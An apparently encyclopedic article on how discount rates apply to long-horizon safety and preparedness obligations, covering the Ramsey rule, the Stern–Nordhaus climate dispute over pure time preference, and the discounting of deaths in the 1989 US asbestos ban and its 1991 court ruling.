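# Discount rates for long-horizon safety and preparedness obligations

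## How discounting works and what goes into the rate

A discount rate is the percentage by which a cost or benefit counts for less in a present decision for each year it lies in the future. Governments, companies and regulators use one to compare costs and benefits that fall in different years, such as those of a flood wall that costs money now and prevents damage for eighty years, or a reactor that earns money for forty years and leaves waste for thousands. The choice of rate matters little over a few years, but over a century or more it can determine whether a safety measure appears worth the money. Much of the modern debate about discounting goes back to 1928, when the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey published a theory of how much a society ought to save.

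### Present value

The present value of a future sum is what it is worth today after discounting. For a benefit b that arrives in t years, at a yearly rate r:

present value = b / (1 + r)^t

A benefit b that arrives in t years is worth b / (1 + r)^t today, where r is the annual discount rate and the fraction 1 / (1 + r)^t is the discount factor. If the benefit is uncertain, b is its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome times its probability. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a supplement to the UK government's handbook for appraising public projects (the Green Book), sets a standard rate of 3.5% for the first thirty years and lower rates after that. At 3.5% the discount factor for year 30 is 0.356, so £1,000 of benefit thirty years away counts as £356. A project's net present value is the sum of its discounted benefits minus the sum of its discounted costs.

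The table gives the present value of 1,000 units.

| Due in | at 1% | at 3% | at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 905 | 744 | 508 |
| 50 years | 608 | 228 | 34 |
| 200 years | 137 | 2.7 | 0.0013 |

At ten years, the lowest rate gives a value less than twice that of the highest, but at two hundred years the value is about a hundred thousand times as large. Governments use rates like these. The US government asks agencies to report results at both 3% and 7%, under 2003 guidance that the second Trump administration has revived, and New Zealand publishes rates of 8% and 2%. Kelleher observes in *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis* that a small change in the rate can turn a recommendation to go slowly on climate policy into one to act at once and at great cost.

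Discounting is separate from adjusting for inflation. Analysts first remove general price rises from the figures, then discount what remains, so adding the inflation rate to the discount rate gives a wrong answer.

### The Ramsey rule

Most discount rates derived from welfare use the Ramsey rule, r = δ + μg. The rule comes from calculating what sacrifice today, made for a future benefit, would leave total welfare over time unchanged.

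Suppose a government takes a small sum p from people today and hands them b in t years. Write c₀ for consumption per person today, c_t for consumption per person in year t, and U′(c) for the extra welfare that one more pound brings to someone who consumes c. The loss today is p × U′(c₀). The gain is b × U′(c_t), multiplied by e^(−δt) if society gives later welfare less weight. At the break-even point the two are equal:

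p × U′(c₀) = b × e^(−δt) × U′(c_t)

Two assumptions finish the job. One is that an extra pound loses value at a steady pace as people get richer, U′(c) = c^(−μ), so that a 1% rise in consumption cuts the value of a further pound by about μ%. The other is that consumption grows at a constant, known rate, c_t = c₀e^(gt). Substituting both:

p / b = e^(−δt) × e^(−μgt) = e^(−(δ + μg)t)

The left side is the discount factor, and the rate that produces it is δ + μg. (The derivation uses continuous compounding. The yearly version differs by a few hundredths of a percentage point.)

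For example, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) recommended δ = 0.5%, μ = 1.25 and g = 1.5% to the UK Treasury, which gives a discount rate of 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% = 2.375%. Over fifty years of such growth, people become about 2.1 times as rich, and an extra pound then does about 39% as much good as it does now. Pure time preference lowers this to roughly 30%, so a pound in fifty years is worth about 30p today. Growing wealth accounts for most of the fall.

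The three terms are different kinds of quantity. Pure time preference, δ, gives later welfare less weight only because it is later. Ramsey thought it should be zero, and the debate over whether he was right has lasted longest in climate economics. Consumption growth, g, is a forecast of yearly growth in real consumption per person, and forecasts become outdated. HM Treasury still uses 2%, while the median respondent to Freeman and Groom's survey expected 1.35% over ten years and 1% over a hundred.

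The elasticity of marginal utility, μ, measures how fast an extra pound loses value to people as they get richer. At μ = 1, it is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. Researchers can estimate μ from behaviour, but choosing a value also commits them to a view about inequality. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, quote the climate economists Stern and Taylor's reply to a proposal to set μ high. Stern and Taylor point out that at μ = 3, a transfer from a wealthy person to someone with a fifth of the resources would still do good even if more than 99% of the money were lost in the process. Anyone who uses a high μ to give less weight to benefits for richer future people ought also to favour enormous redistribution now.

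The rate also depends on what is being discounted. Heal's *Discounting* separates the rate for welfare, which is δ alone, from the rate for consumption, which also includes the growth term. HM Treasury applies this distinction to health. It discounts added years of life at 1.5% instead of 3.5%, because a year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. Freeman and Groom would abolish the special rate and instead raise the money value of a healthy year by about μg annually. The two methods give nearly the same result, which suggests that a consideration can be included either in the rate or in the estimate of benefits.

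The derivation of the rule also assumes that the project is small relative to the whole economy. A project large enough to change the growth rate has no discount rate in the ordinary sense, so Freeman and Groom recommend a full comparison of welfare with and without it. They recommend the same when nobody can list the possible outcomes or assign probabilities to them. Such cases, they suggest, may include very severe pandemics, nuclear war and catastrophic disruption from AI. But they warn that people often claim this kind of ignorance when the probabilities are merely hard to estimate.

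### Reasons for discounting

People discount for at least five reasons, and a single percentage hides which of them is at work.

The simplest component of the discount rate is impatience, written δ. It applies even if the benefit is certain and the people who receive it are no richer than we are.

The μg term discounts future money on the assumption that people will be richer. If people in 2150 are poorer than people today, the term turns negative, and a pound for them should count for more than a pound for us. The term therefore uses time only as a rough proxy for wealth. Beard and Kaczmarek report the philosopher Derek Parfit's objection that some future people will be badly off, and that it is wrong to discount their welfare because their contemporaries are rich. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, goes further and calls the use of a social discount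 rate for climate policy unhelpful and misleading.

Discounting for the return on other investments compares sums of money and does not change the weight given to anyone's welfare. If a fund reliably earns 3% a year above inflation, 228 units invested today become 1,000 in fifty years, so a measure that costs 400 today to deliver 1,000 in that year is a poor buy. This holds only if somebody makes the alternative investment, leaves it untouched for fifty years and passes the proceeds to the people who would otherwise have had the protection. Appraisals tend to leave this condition unstated.

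The benefit may also never arrive. A later government may cancel the programme. Technological change may make existing safety work useless, at a yearly rate called the obsolescence rate, λ. Or humanity may go extinct, with a yearly probability called the extinction hazard, M. A constant risk of this kind acts like a discount rate. If a benefit has a 2% chance of being lost each year, reducing its expected size by 2% a year and discounting at 3% gives the same present value as discounting the full benefit at about 5.1%.

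Most such risks are not steady, though. A one-off 10% chance that parliament scraps a scheme next year cuts the expected value of every later benefit by a tenth, whether the benefit falls in year 10 or year 100. To get the same effect through the discount rate, an analyst would have to add about 1 percentage point for the benefit in year 10 and 0.1 for the benefit in year 100. Putting the 10% in the forecast is far simpler. Parfit wanted even the background risk of extinction handled that way, and Freeman and Groom say the same of obsolescence. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that with extinction the difference is largely one of wording. They would keep that risk in the rate because it accumulates, since humanity needs to die out only once for every later benefit to be lost. They confine this to the background risk, which the decision at hand does not affect. Where a policy raises or lowers the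 risk, the analyst has to count that change as a cost or benefit of the policy.

In discounting, economists use "risk" to mean systematic risk, the degree to which a project's benefits rise and fall with the wealth of society as a whole. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be normal or in a slump that halves everyone's consumption. With μ = 1, an extra pound is worth twice as much in the slump. A toll road that earns £10 million only in the normal economy and a stockpile that saves £10 million only in the slump have the same expected benefit, £5 million, but the stockpile is worth twice as much in welfare terms. Economists therefore add a premium to the rate for projects like the road and, if they are consistent, subtract one for projects like the stockpile. A project whose success does not depend on the state of the economy needs no premium, however uncertain it is.

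Official rates do not always keep these apart. The UK's 3.5% consists of 0.5% for δ, 2% for growing wealth and 1% for what HM Treasury calls catastrophic risk, which covers disruptions such as natural disasters and includes a small premium for systematic risk. Freeman and Groom want the rate to reflect only how far away a benefit is and its systematic risk, with everything else included in the estimate of benefits. They quote one of their survey respondents: "Please embed as little as possible in the discount rate." That seems right for safety work, because a forecast about cancellation or obsolescence is much easier to challenge and correct when it is listed separately than when it is half a percentage point of the discount rate.

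### Rates from welfare and rates from markets

There are two schools of thought on how to set the discount rate. Prescriptivists base it on judgements about welfare, choosing δ and μ on ethical grounds and combining them with a growth forecast. Descriptivists base it on the returns that savers and investors actually earn. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) describes this as the difference between the rates people should apply and the rates they do apply. Kelleher and Wagner (2018) trace the usual names for the two schools to a chapter by Kenneth Arrow and colleagues in the IPCC's 1996 assessment.

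Market rates are attractive because anyone can check them, and because a welfare-based rate far below them has consequences that few governments would accept. Freeman and Groom give the example of a ten-year government bond that pays £4 a year and yields 5% on the market, assuming no inflation. It sells for £92.21. Discounted at the Green Book rate, the payments the government would save by buying the bond back are worth £104.45. By its own method, the Treasury gains £12.24 on every bond it buys back, so it should keep buying them back before it builds anything.

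But markets give only partial guidance on long-horizon discount rates. On 31 March 2026, the Bank of England's estimates of real yields on government debt were −0.48% at two and a half years and 2.17% at twenty-five. The series ends at forty years, and no market price exists for a harm two centuries away. Yields also move for reasons unrelated to anyone's view of the future. Freeman and Groom attribute the negative real yields of the late 2010s and early 2020s largely to central bank purchases and pension regulation. Today's yields also don't reflect the preferences of people who will be born in 2150, because they can't trade in the bond market.

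Welfare-based rates have the opposite weakness. Nobody can observe the true rate, even with hindsight, so there is no record of past errors to learn from. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, conclude that neither method is immune to criticism, and that the market approach would not be entirely persuasive even if markets were perfect. Experts mostly mix the two. In surveys that Freeman and Groom cite, the median economist gave welfare considerations 70% of the weight in setting a very long-term rate, and the median philosopher 80%. As a compromise, Freeman and Groom treat the rate as a welfare concept and market returns as evidence about its size. That is reasonable over thirty years, but over two hundred there is almost no market evidence, so the rate has to rest on ethical judgements alone.

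### Duties and investments

A safety or preparedness obligation is a duty to bear costs now, or to stay able to act later, against a harm that may fall on other people, perhaps generations away. For example, a company that has to seal a waste store bears a cost now, while a health ministry that funds an idle vaccine plant pays to stay able to act later.

An analyst who treats a long-term safety or preparedness obligation as an investment asks whether its discounted benefits exceed its discounted costs. Suppose a barrier costs 100 today and prevents 1,000 of damage in two hundred years. At a 1% discount rate, that benefit is worth 137 today and the barrier is built, but at 3% it is worth only 2.7 and the money is spent elsewhere. This approach allows gains to some people to make up for harm to others, and it assumes that nothing is owed to anyone in particular.

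When the obligation is treated as a duty, some outcomes are ruled out first, and the analyst compares only the options that remain. The barrier is then compared with cheaper ways of giving the same protection, rather than with a road or a school. Discounting is still needed for that comparison and for working out how much to set aside. If the duty will cost 1,000 in fifty years and a safe fund earns 1% a year, the duty holder needs 608 today. The 1% is a forecast of the fund's return, not a measure of how much the people protected matter.

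Keeping the investment method and lowering the rate does not achieve the same result, as Freeman and Groom show using a model economy that depends on a fixed stock of an exhaustible resource. The economy could sustain constant consumption forever, but the plan that maximises discounted welfare eventually drives consumption towards zero, whether δ is 3% or 1%. The lower rate shifts consumption towards later generations without guaranteeing them a minimum. If people in the distant future are owed a minimum, the analyst has to include it as a constraint.

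Meeting a duty still uses resources that could go elsewhere, and a government with ten duties and money for six must again rank them. Calling something a duty also doesn't settle how strict the limit should be when the chance of harm is one in ten thousand. Beard and Kaczmarek also argue that obligations to particular people generally weaken as ties to them loosen over time, so a duty may weaken the further ahead it extends, though for reasons unrelated to rates of return.

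Analysts therefore need to ask which reasons for discounting apply to a particular harm, and whether each belongs in the discount rate, in the forecast of benefits, or in a limit on what present people may trade away. The same questions arise for climate damage, asbestos, buried waste, pandemics, human extinction and safety work on AI.

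## Climate change: should distant welfare count for less?

Most of the harm from carbon dioxide emitted today will fall on people who live decades or centuries from now, so climate policy depends heavily on how much their welfare counts. In late 2006 the British government published the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, led by Nicholas Stern, then head of the Government Economic Service. It estimated that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of at least 5% of world output every year, "now and forever", and possibly 20%, and it called for immediate deep cuts in emissions. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who had spent decades modelling the economics of climate change, disagreed and traced the review's urgency to a single assumption about discounting.

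Nordhaus agreed with the Review that polluters everywhere should pay a price for carbon, and he thought its results were right in direction, if not in size. But in his own models, the best policy was what he called a climate-policy ramp, with modest emissions cuts at first and much sharper ones later. He argued that while other investments earn high returns, a society does better to invest in those and shift towards cutting emissions as it grows richer.

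### The two discount rates

Stern's discount rate was about 1.4%, which *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) describes as much lower than the rates in traditional climate models. The usual figure for Nordhaus is about 4.3%, based on the values in his 1990s models. The Ramsey rule, r = δ + μg, breaks down each rate as follows.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.1% | 3% |
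| Elasticity of marginal utility, μ | 1 | 1 |
| Consumption growth, g | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Discount rate, r | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Present value of a loss of 1,000 in 100 years | 249 | 15 |
| Present value of a loss of 1,000 in 200 years | 62 | 0.2 |

A loss in a hundred years keeps about 25% of its size at Stern's rate and 1.5% at Nordhaus's, a seventeenfold difference, and all of it comes from δ. Growth alone cuts the loss to about 27%, because people will be 3.6 times as rich. Stern's δ then takes off another tenth, while Nordhaus's δ leaves only a twentieth of what remains. (When Nordhaus complains that the Review's "social discount rate" is essentially zero, he means δ and not the full 1.4%.)

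δ matters even more because most of the damage comes late. Nordhaus points out that in the Review's high-damage scenario, average losses are below 1% of world output in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200. The Review nevertheless reports an average loss of 14.4% a year from now on, because a near-zero δ gives great weight to the centuries after 2200.

Nordhaus defended his δ on empirical rather than ethical grounds. He argued that the return on capital and the growth rate are observable, so a model must choose δ and μ together to fit them. With a return of 4.3% and growth of 1.3%, μ = 1 requires δ = 3%, μ = 2 requires δ = 1.7%, and μ = 3 requires δ = 0.4%. He objected that Stern had set both too low to match the returns that people earn. That is a fair criticism of the Review as a description of the economy, but it does not single out 3% as the right δ, since all three pairs fit equally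 well. Freeman and Groom add that a δ calculated this way picks up every other error in the model, so a mistake about growth, risk, taxes or market frictions shows up as impatience.

The choice between those pairs matters most if growth is slower than expected. If consumption stops growing altogether, a loss in a hundred years counts for 5% as much as the same loss today with δ = 3% and μ = 1, but 67% as much with δ = 0.4% and μ = 3. This is because a high δ reduces the weight given to later people however poor they are, whereas a high μ reduces it only if they are richer than people today.

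### The case for equal weight

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, assumed that a community would not discount later enjoyments relative to earlier ones. He called such discounting "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. Freeman and Groom recount that Arthur Pigou blamed a defect in our ability to see ahead, and that Roy Harrod thought pure time preference a polite name for greed. Robert Solow accepted that individuals may be impatient, but held that people deliberating together on behalf of society ought to act as if δ, the rate of pure time preference, were zero.

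Suppose a drought ruins a farmer in 2040, and an identical drought ruins an equally poor farmer in 2140. Anyone who gives the second farmer's hardship less weight needs a morally relevant difference between them, and the date does not seem to be one. Yet at a pure time discount rate (δ) of 3% a year, the second farmer's hardship counts for about a twentieth as much as the first's.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared distance in time with distance in space. Someone who shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a stranger can't plead that the stranger was far away. Parfit thought a victim's distance in time was no better an excuse. In 1992 he and the economist Tyler Cowen argued that people who discount for time are usually worried about something else, such as the chance that a benefit never arrives, and should discount for that instead.

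Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, argues that analysts need not choose between zero and 3% for δ, the discount rate on future welfare, because they can use δ to discount for probability. He would base it on the chance that some event outside the analyst's model makes the policy irrelevant. The event must be equally likely whichever policy the government picks, and its aftermath must be equally good or bad. Extinction from an unrelated cause usually meets these conditions. A plague does not if the policy affects how many people are alive to catch it. His method gives a low but positive δ, which makes it attractive to anyone who dislikes both zero and 3%. But this δ reflects only the chance that the policy will become irrelevant, so it gives no reason to care less about later welfare that does arrive.

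The philosopher John Broome takes a similar view to Cowen and Parfit, and also objects that pure discounting makes an event's importance depend on when someone judges it. At 3%, a famine in 2126 counts about a nineteenth as much as an equally severe famine in 2026. Applied backwards, the same rate makes such a famine in 1926 about nineteen times as important as one today, which hardly anyone believes. Giving less weight to the past as well avoids this result, but then people in 2226 will think the famine of 2126 worse than the famine of 2026, while people today think the opposite, even if both groups know the same facts.

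Beard and Kaczmarek defend pure time preference, but they agree that it would be absurd to call present welfare better than future welfare. They argue that people who live at a particular time can have reasons to care more about some welfare than other welfare, just as a parent cares more about her own child without believing the child is worth more than a stranger. Ramsey seems to have found this view attractive too. In another text, which they quote, he described his picture of the world as drawn in perspective, with human beings filling the foreground, and said that the eventual cooling of the world had almost no present value at compound discount.

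### Infinite horizons and a loss that begins in 2200

The most technical argument for a positive δ comes from the economist Tjalling Koopmans. If humanity has no fixed end date, then without discounting, one unit of welfare every year and two units every year both add up to infinity, so comparing totals can't show which future is better. Koopmans asked what a consistent ranking of endless futures would have to look like. He assumed, roughly, that delaying two futures by a year should not change which is better, that years can be valued separately, and that tiny changes in a future should not cause jumps in its ranking. Freeman and Groom note that such conditions allow a ranking only if δ is above zero. Ramsey had avoided the problem by assuming that welfare has a maximum, which he called bliss, and looking for the path with the smallest total shortfall from it, which can be finite.

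Mintz-Woo reports that Broome draws the opposite conclusion from Koopmans's result. Broome argues that if plausible-looking axioms require us to care less about people because of when they live, one of the axioms must be wrong, and he rejects the one about tiny changes. Even if we accept all the axioms, they don't determine how large δ should be, so they can't help us choose between Stern and Nordhaus. A δ of 0.01% would satisfy them, and it leaves welfare in a hundred years with 99% of its weight. Discounting for a small yearly chance of extinction, which was Stern's own reason for using 0.1%, would also satisfy them.

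Koopmans also advised against settling on a value of δ before seeing what it implies. Nordhaus quotes this advice and follows it with an example. Suppose scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will cost 0.01% of world output every year forever, starting in 2200. Nordhaus calculated that, on the Review's assumptions, the world should be willing to pay 15% of a year's consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it, a result he thought completely absurd.

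A simplified calculation shows where such a number comes from. At μ = 1, growth does not affect the result, because people in 2300 will be richer, so an extra pound will mean less to them, but 0.01% of their output will also be more pounds, and the two effects cancel. The result then depends only on δ. At δ = 0.1%, all the years after 2200 together weigh as much as about 820 years at today's weight, and 820 times 0.01% is about 8% of a year's consumption. (Nordhaus got his higher figure from the Review's own model.) At δ = 1% the result falls to 0.14%, and at 3% to 0.001%.

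This argument against a near-zero δ is weaker than it looks, because the result also depends on two other assumptions. The first is that the damage lasts. Half of the 8% comes from losses after about the year 2900, so the calculation assumes that nobody finds a cheap repair in seven centuries. If people repair the wrinkle after a hundred years, the 8% drops to 0.8%. The second is that μ equals 1. At μ = 2, with δ still at 0.1% and growth at 1.3%, removing the wrinkle is worth only about 0.05% of a year's consumption. So a person who finds $7 trillion absurd can reject the forecast of lasting damage or the low μ and still give later welfare nearly equal weight. But she has to accept that a tiny yearly loss can be large in total if it continues for thousands of years and the people who suffer it are no richer than we are.

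Freeman and Groom offer a simpler test. In an economy without growth or risk, a government with δ = 0 would not care whether it got a hospital today or an identical one in 140 years, or in a thousand. That seems wrong. But with δ = 0.5%, the government would value one hospital today the same as two in 140 years, and Freeman and Groom think that choice is obvious too, so a modest δ doesn't remove the oddity. Both results may seem odd partly because nobody can really imagine a 140-year wait without any risk that the hospital never gets built.

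### How much should the present give up?

Ramsey admitted that his rule for saving, which gives future welfare equal weight, requires far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. Under the rule, the amount saved, multiplied by the extra welfare from spending one more pound, should equal the gap between bliss and present welfare. His example is a family that earns £500 a year. If the family spends £200, its welfare is 3 on his scale, where bliss is 8, so the gap is 5. At that level of spending, another pound adds about 1/60 of a unit of welfare. The family should therefore save the other £300, or 60% of its income, because 300 × 1/60 = 5.

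Later economists used this to argue for a positive δ. Kenneth Arrow held that a generation may give some priority to its own members while keeping duties to later ones, so a rule that requires it to live in poverty for its descendants must be wrong. Partha Dasgupta has made a similar point about growth models in which capital keeps earning a good return.

The standard calculation assumes that every pound of capital earns a fixed return r, however much capital there is. If people save a share s of their income, then capital, income and consumption all grow at the rate sr. Under the Ramsey rule, the best growth rate for consumption is g = (r − δ)/μ. Setting the two growth rates equal gives:

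s = (r − δ) / (μr)

With a return of 4%, the share of income that people should save is as follows.

| | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1 | 97.5% | 75% | 25% |
| μ = 2 | 49% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| μ = 3 | 32.5% | 25% | 8% |

Stern's values of δ and μ imply that a society should save 97.5% of its income. A society that had been consuming 75% of its income would have to cut this to 2.5%, a thirtieth of the former level, which is more than any plausible duty to the future requires. Even with growth of 3.9% a year, consumption would take about 87 years to return to its old level.

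The 97.5% required saving rate counts more against combining a near-zero δ with μ = 1 than against a near-zero δ alone. If δ stays at 0.1% and μ rises to 3, the required saving rate falls to 32.5%. Getting the same result with μ = 1 would take a δ of 2.7%, which cuts the weight of welfare in a hundred years to 7%. Raising μ also addresses the complaint more directly. It seems unfair for poor people to make sacrifices for much richer descendants, and μ measures how much their being richer matters. A higher δ would reduce what we owe even to descendants who are poorer than us.

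Stern can't simply switch to μ = 3, though. At 1.3% growth, that would raise his discount rate to 4%, and a climate loss in a hundred years would then count for 2% of its size, close to Nordhaus's figure. It would also commit him to enormous transfers to today's poor, the same implication that he and Taylor objected to in Nordhaus's position. The saving objection therefore challenges the Review's case for urgent action by raising doubts about μ, but it gives no reason to think that later welfare matters less.

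The assumption of a fixed return also exaggerates the problem. In more ordinary growth models, extra capital earns less and less, and better technology produces some growth without extra saving. When such an economy grows steadily, its saving rate equals capital's share of income times g/r. With a capital share of one third and Stern's rates, that is 1/3 × 1.3/1.4, or about 31%. (In the model behind the table, all income goes to capital, so the share is 1.) Ramsey had already noted that inventions which make income easier to earn are a reason to save less now, although inventions that create new wants are a reason to save more.

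Some sacrifices might still be too large even with better assumptions. Parfit's answer was that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for later ones. This limits what present people owe without giving later welfare less weight. It leads to different decisions from discounting when protection requires little sacrifice. Suppose a measure that takes one unit of welfare today prevents a loss of 100 units in two hundred years. At δ = 3%, the 100 units are worth 0.27 today, so the government rejects the measure even though it would burden nobody much. Under a limit on sacrifice, the government adopts it. Stern's proposals would probably have fitted within such a limit, since the Review estimated their cost at around 1% of world output a year.

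Freeman and Groom describe a version of this idea by Kelleher, who would keep δ at zero in the welfare calculation and check separately whether the burden on present people is fair. They worry that no institution may carry out that check reliably, in which case a small positive δ may serve as a rough safeguard. This is a reason for caution about a rule that governments would apply automatically, but a small δ is a poor safeguard. A δ of 0.5% still allows a saving rate of 87.5% when μ = 1 and the return is 4%, and it reduces the weight of cheap and costly measures alike.

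Tarsney raises another problem with using demandingness to justify discounting. If we may give future people less weight because they demand so much of us, then we should also be allowed to give less weight to people who live far away, because today's poor demand a lot of us too. Mintz-Woo replies that the two cases differ hugely in scale. He argues that rich countries acting together could end extreme poverty at little cost to themselves, whereas without discounting, everyone now alive would be a slave to future people. That may be true, but a limit on how much anyone must sacrifice would deal with the far future just as well, without treating distance in time differently from distance in space.

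Nordhaus lists ethical positions that don't depend on δ. One is that each generation should leave behind at least as much capital as it inherited, including nature and technology. Another, based on John Rawls's theory of justice, is to make the poorest generation as well off as possible. If growth continues, the poorest generation is the present one, so on this view it should consume more and leave climate policy to its richer descendants. A third is to prepare for the riskiest path, for example by stockpiling vaccines and grain. Nordhaus is right that equal concern for all generations doesn't lead to a single climate policy. But these positions are rules about what each generation owes, and someone could adopt any of them with δ at zero.

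### Family ties and democratic consent

Most people believe they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Beard and Kaczmarek cite the common view that a parent may refuse to steer a runaway trolley towards her own child, even to save five other people. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen extends this to whole generations. The next generation as a whole are the children of everyone now alive, and each later generation is more distantly related. So present people may have reason to care more about the generations closest to them, which would look much like pure time preference.

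Mogensen concedes that the relevant distance is in the family tree rather than in time, so kinship can't fully explain a yearly rate. It also doesn't support a high one. At δ = 3%, the welfare of people living sixty years from now, many of them the grandchildren of today's adults, counts 17% as much as ours, which few grandparents would accept. At 0.5% it counts 74% as much, which is easier to accept.

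Climate change also differs from most cases in which people rightly favour their families, because emissions harm people. A father may buy his daughter a bicycle instead of giving the money to a child abroad, but he may not dump his rubbish in that child's garden to save on collection fees. Parfit likewise was willing to let special ties affect how people share out benefits, but much less willing to let them excuse serious harm. The argument from kinship is therefore weaker for climate policy than for policies such as public saving.

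Another defence of a positive δ appeals to democracy. Governments answer to voters, who are impatient, so an official who sets δ at zero may be imposing a private philosophy on people who don't share it. Critics of utilitarianism call this "Government House" ethics, and Dasgupta warns that experts can't take the democratic element out of social ethics. Nordhaus's reliance on market returns has a similar appeal. He has compared his method to that of a marine biologist, who can study what sea creatures eat without judging it.

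But it is hard to say which preferences a democratic government should follow. In experiments with small private sums over short periods, people discount at around 30% a year, a rate no government would use to plan a sea wall. Freeman and Groom distinguish between choices that people make for themselves and judgements they make as citizens. When researchers ask people to choose between public benefits for different generations, the answers usually imply a rate of 1% or less. However, a 2026 study by Disque and colleagues found about 4%, and answers change with the wording of the question.

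Market returns may also understate how much people care about the future. If parents care about other families' children as well as their own, one family's saving for its children also benefits other families, but no family takes this into account when deciding how much to save. In an example by Frikk Nesje that Freeman and Groom discuss, concern for other families' descendants only 10–20% above the altruism inferred from saving lowers the efficient discount rate by 20–40%.

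The people who will suffer most of the damage from climate change have no vote. Parfit distinguished whether a government may overrule its citizens from whether the citizens are right. A large majority in favour of δ = 3% might settle what a government is entitled to do, but the majority could still be wrong about how much later people matter. Democracy gives officials a reason to publish their value of δ and defend it, but voters still need other grounds for choosing which value to support.

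### What experts now recommend

Surveys of experts give values of δ well below Nordhaus's original 3%. Freeman and Groom summarise a 2018 survey of economists by Drupp and colleagues, in which the mean was 1.1%, the median 0.5% and the most common answer zero. About 38% of responses were between zero and 0.1%. In a 2023 study by Nesje and colleagues, economists again gave a mean of 1.1% and a median of 0.5%, while philosophers gave a mean of 0.9% and a median of zero. Freeman and Groom's own survey for the 2026 UK review also had a median of 0.5% among the 68 people who answered the question. The median among the nine invited experts was 0.1%, but nine is too few to show that expert opinion has changed.

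The median of 0.5% is halfway between the views of people who think any pure time preference is a mistake and those of people who accept 1% or more, and it isn't obvious that a moral disagreement should be settled at the midpoint. The economist Antony Millner has suggested another approach. He finds that if people with different values of δ all admit they might change their minds, they will agree about the very long run, and the lowest δ any of them takes seriously will come to dominate. If any of them takes zero seriously, δ tends towards zero for the distant future. The result depends on everyone being open-minded, but it gives people who favour a positive δ for the next thirty years a reason to use a lower one for the next three hundred.

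Experts now also use a higher μ than Stern did. The table applies three recent combinations of δ and μ to a loss a hundred years from now. It keeps growth at 1.3%, as in the original dispute, and does not adjust for risk. DICE-2023, which Nordhaus built with Lint Barrage, is the latest version of his climate model.

| | δ | μ | Discount rate | Share of the loss that counts today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
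| Median philosopher, 2023 survey | 0.075% | 1.25 | 1.7% | 19% |
| Freeman and Groom | 0.5% | 1.25 | 2.1% | 12% |
| DICE-2023 | 1% | 1.5 | 2.95% | 5% |

The highest of these shares is less than four times the lowest, compared with seventeen times in 2006. But Nordhaus's overall rate has hardly fallen, because DICE-2023 adds a premium for systematic risk, on the assumption that cutting emissions pays off somewhat more when the world is rich. With a safe return of 2%, a market risk premium of 5% and half the market's exposure to risk, the near-term required return is about 4.5%. Much of the disagreement that was once about δ is now about whether cutting emissions pays off most when the world is rich or poor, a question that evidence about the climate and the economy can help answer.

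Freeman and Groom want the UK Treasury to stop asking for a separate calculation with δ set to zero. They argue that people who want δ = 0 often worry about sustainability or disasters, and that separate tests and a lower rate for distant years address those worries better. That may be true of many projects, but it is no answer to someone who simply thinks that a person's welfare in 2126 matters as much as a person's welfare today, since Freeman and Groom's δ of 0.5% gives welfare in 2126 61% of the weight of welfare today.

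## Asbestos: may future deaths be discounted?

Climate models mostly express damage as lost income, while rules on toxic substances mainly prevent deaths. Many people who accept that a dollar in thirty years is worth less than a dollar today refuse to say the same of a death. American regulators can't avoid the question of whether to discount deaths, because they often have to weigh a rule's cost against the lives it would save. Asbestos is a hard case because its fibres cause lung cancer, asbestosis and mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs), often decades after a worker breathes them in. An asbestos rule therefore costs money now and saves lives much later.

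### The 1989 ban and the 1991 ruling

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began work on an asbestos rule in 1979. The final rule, EPA's *Asbestos* (1989), banned almost all asbestos products in three stages: floor tiles and roofing felt by August 1990, brake linings for new cars by 1993, and pipes, shingles and replacement brake parts by 1996. Rothschild (2024) describes a battle over the ban's cost-benefit analysis between the EPA and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews regulations. The EPA estimated that the ban would cost $450–800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted them at 3% a year.

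Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges reasoned that the EPA had to discount costs, since a bill due now is worse than the same bill due later. They thought discounting costs but not lives would skew the result, so the agency should discount both "to preserve an apples-to-apples comparison". They accepted the 3% rate because real interest rates had historically stayed between 2% and 4%.

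The judges also objected that the EPA had discounted each death from the date of exposure instead of the date of injury. Their illustration compares a worker who breathes in a harmless trace of asbestos with one who breathes in a massive dose, which confuses dose with delay, but the objection holds without it. Discounting 202 lives to 148 is equivalent to placing every death about ten and a half years away. If the disease takes another thirty years to kill, the correction lowers the 148 to 61 and raises the cost per life saved from $3–5 million to $7–13 million.

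The ban would have failed at any discount rate. The statute required the EPA to choose the least burdensome rule that gave adequate protection, and the agency had never estimated what milder rules would save. It also had not weighed the dangers of the substitutes, some of which were known carcinogens, and it had adopted one method of estimating exposure after the hearings closed. The judges offered their remarks on discounting as guidance for the EPA's second attempt, but Sunstein and Rowell (2007), in *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits*, read them as suggesting that the law requires agencies to use the same rate for lives and dollars. Congress dropped the least-burdensome test in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American firms still imported.

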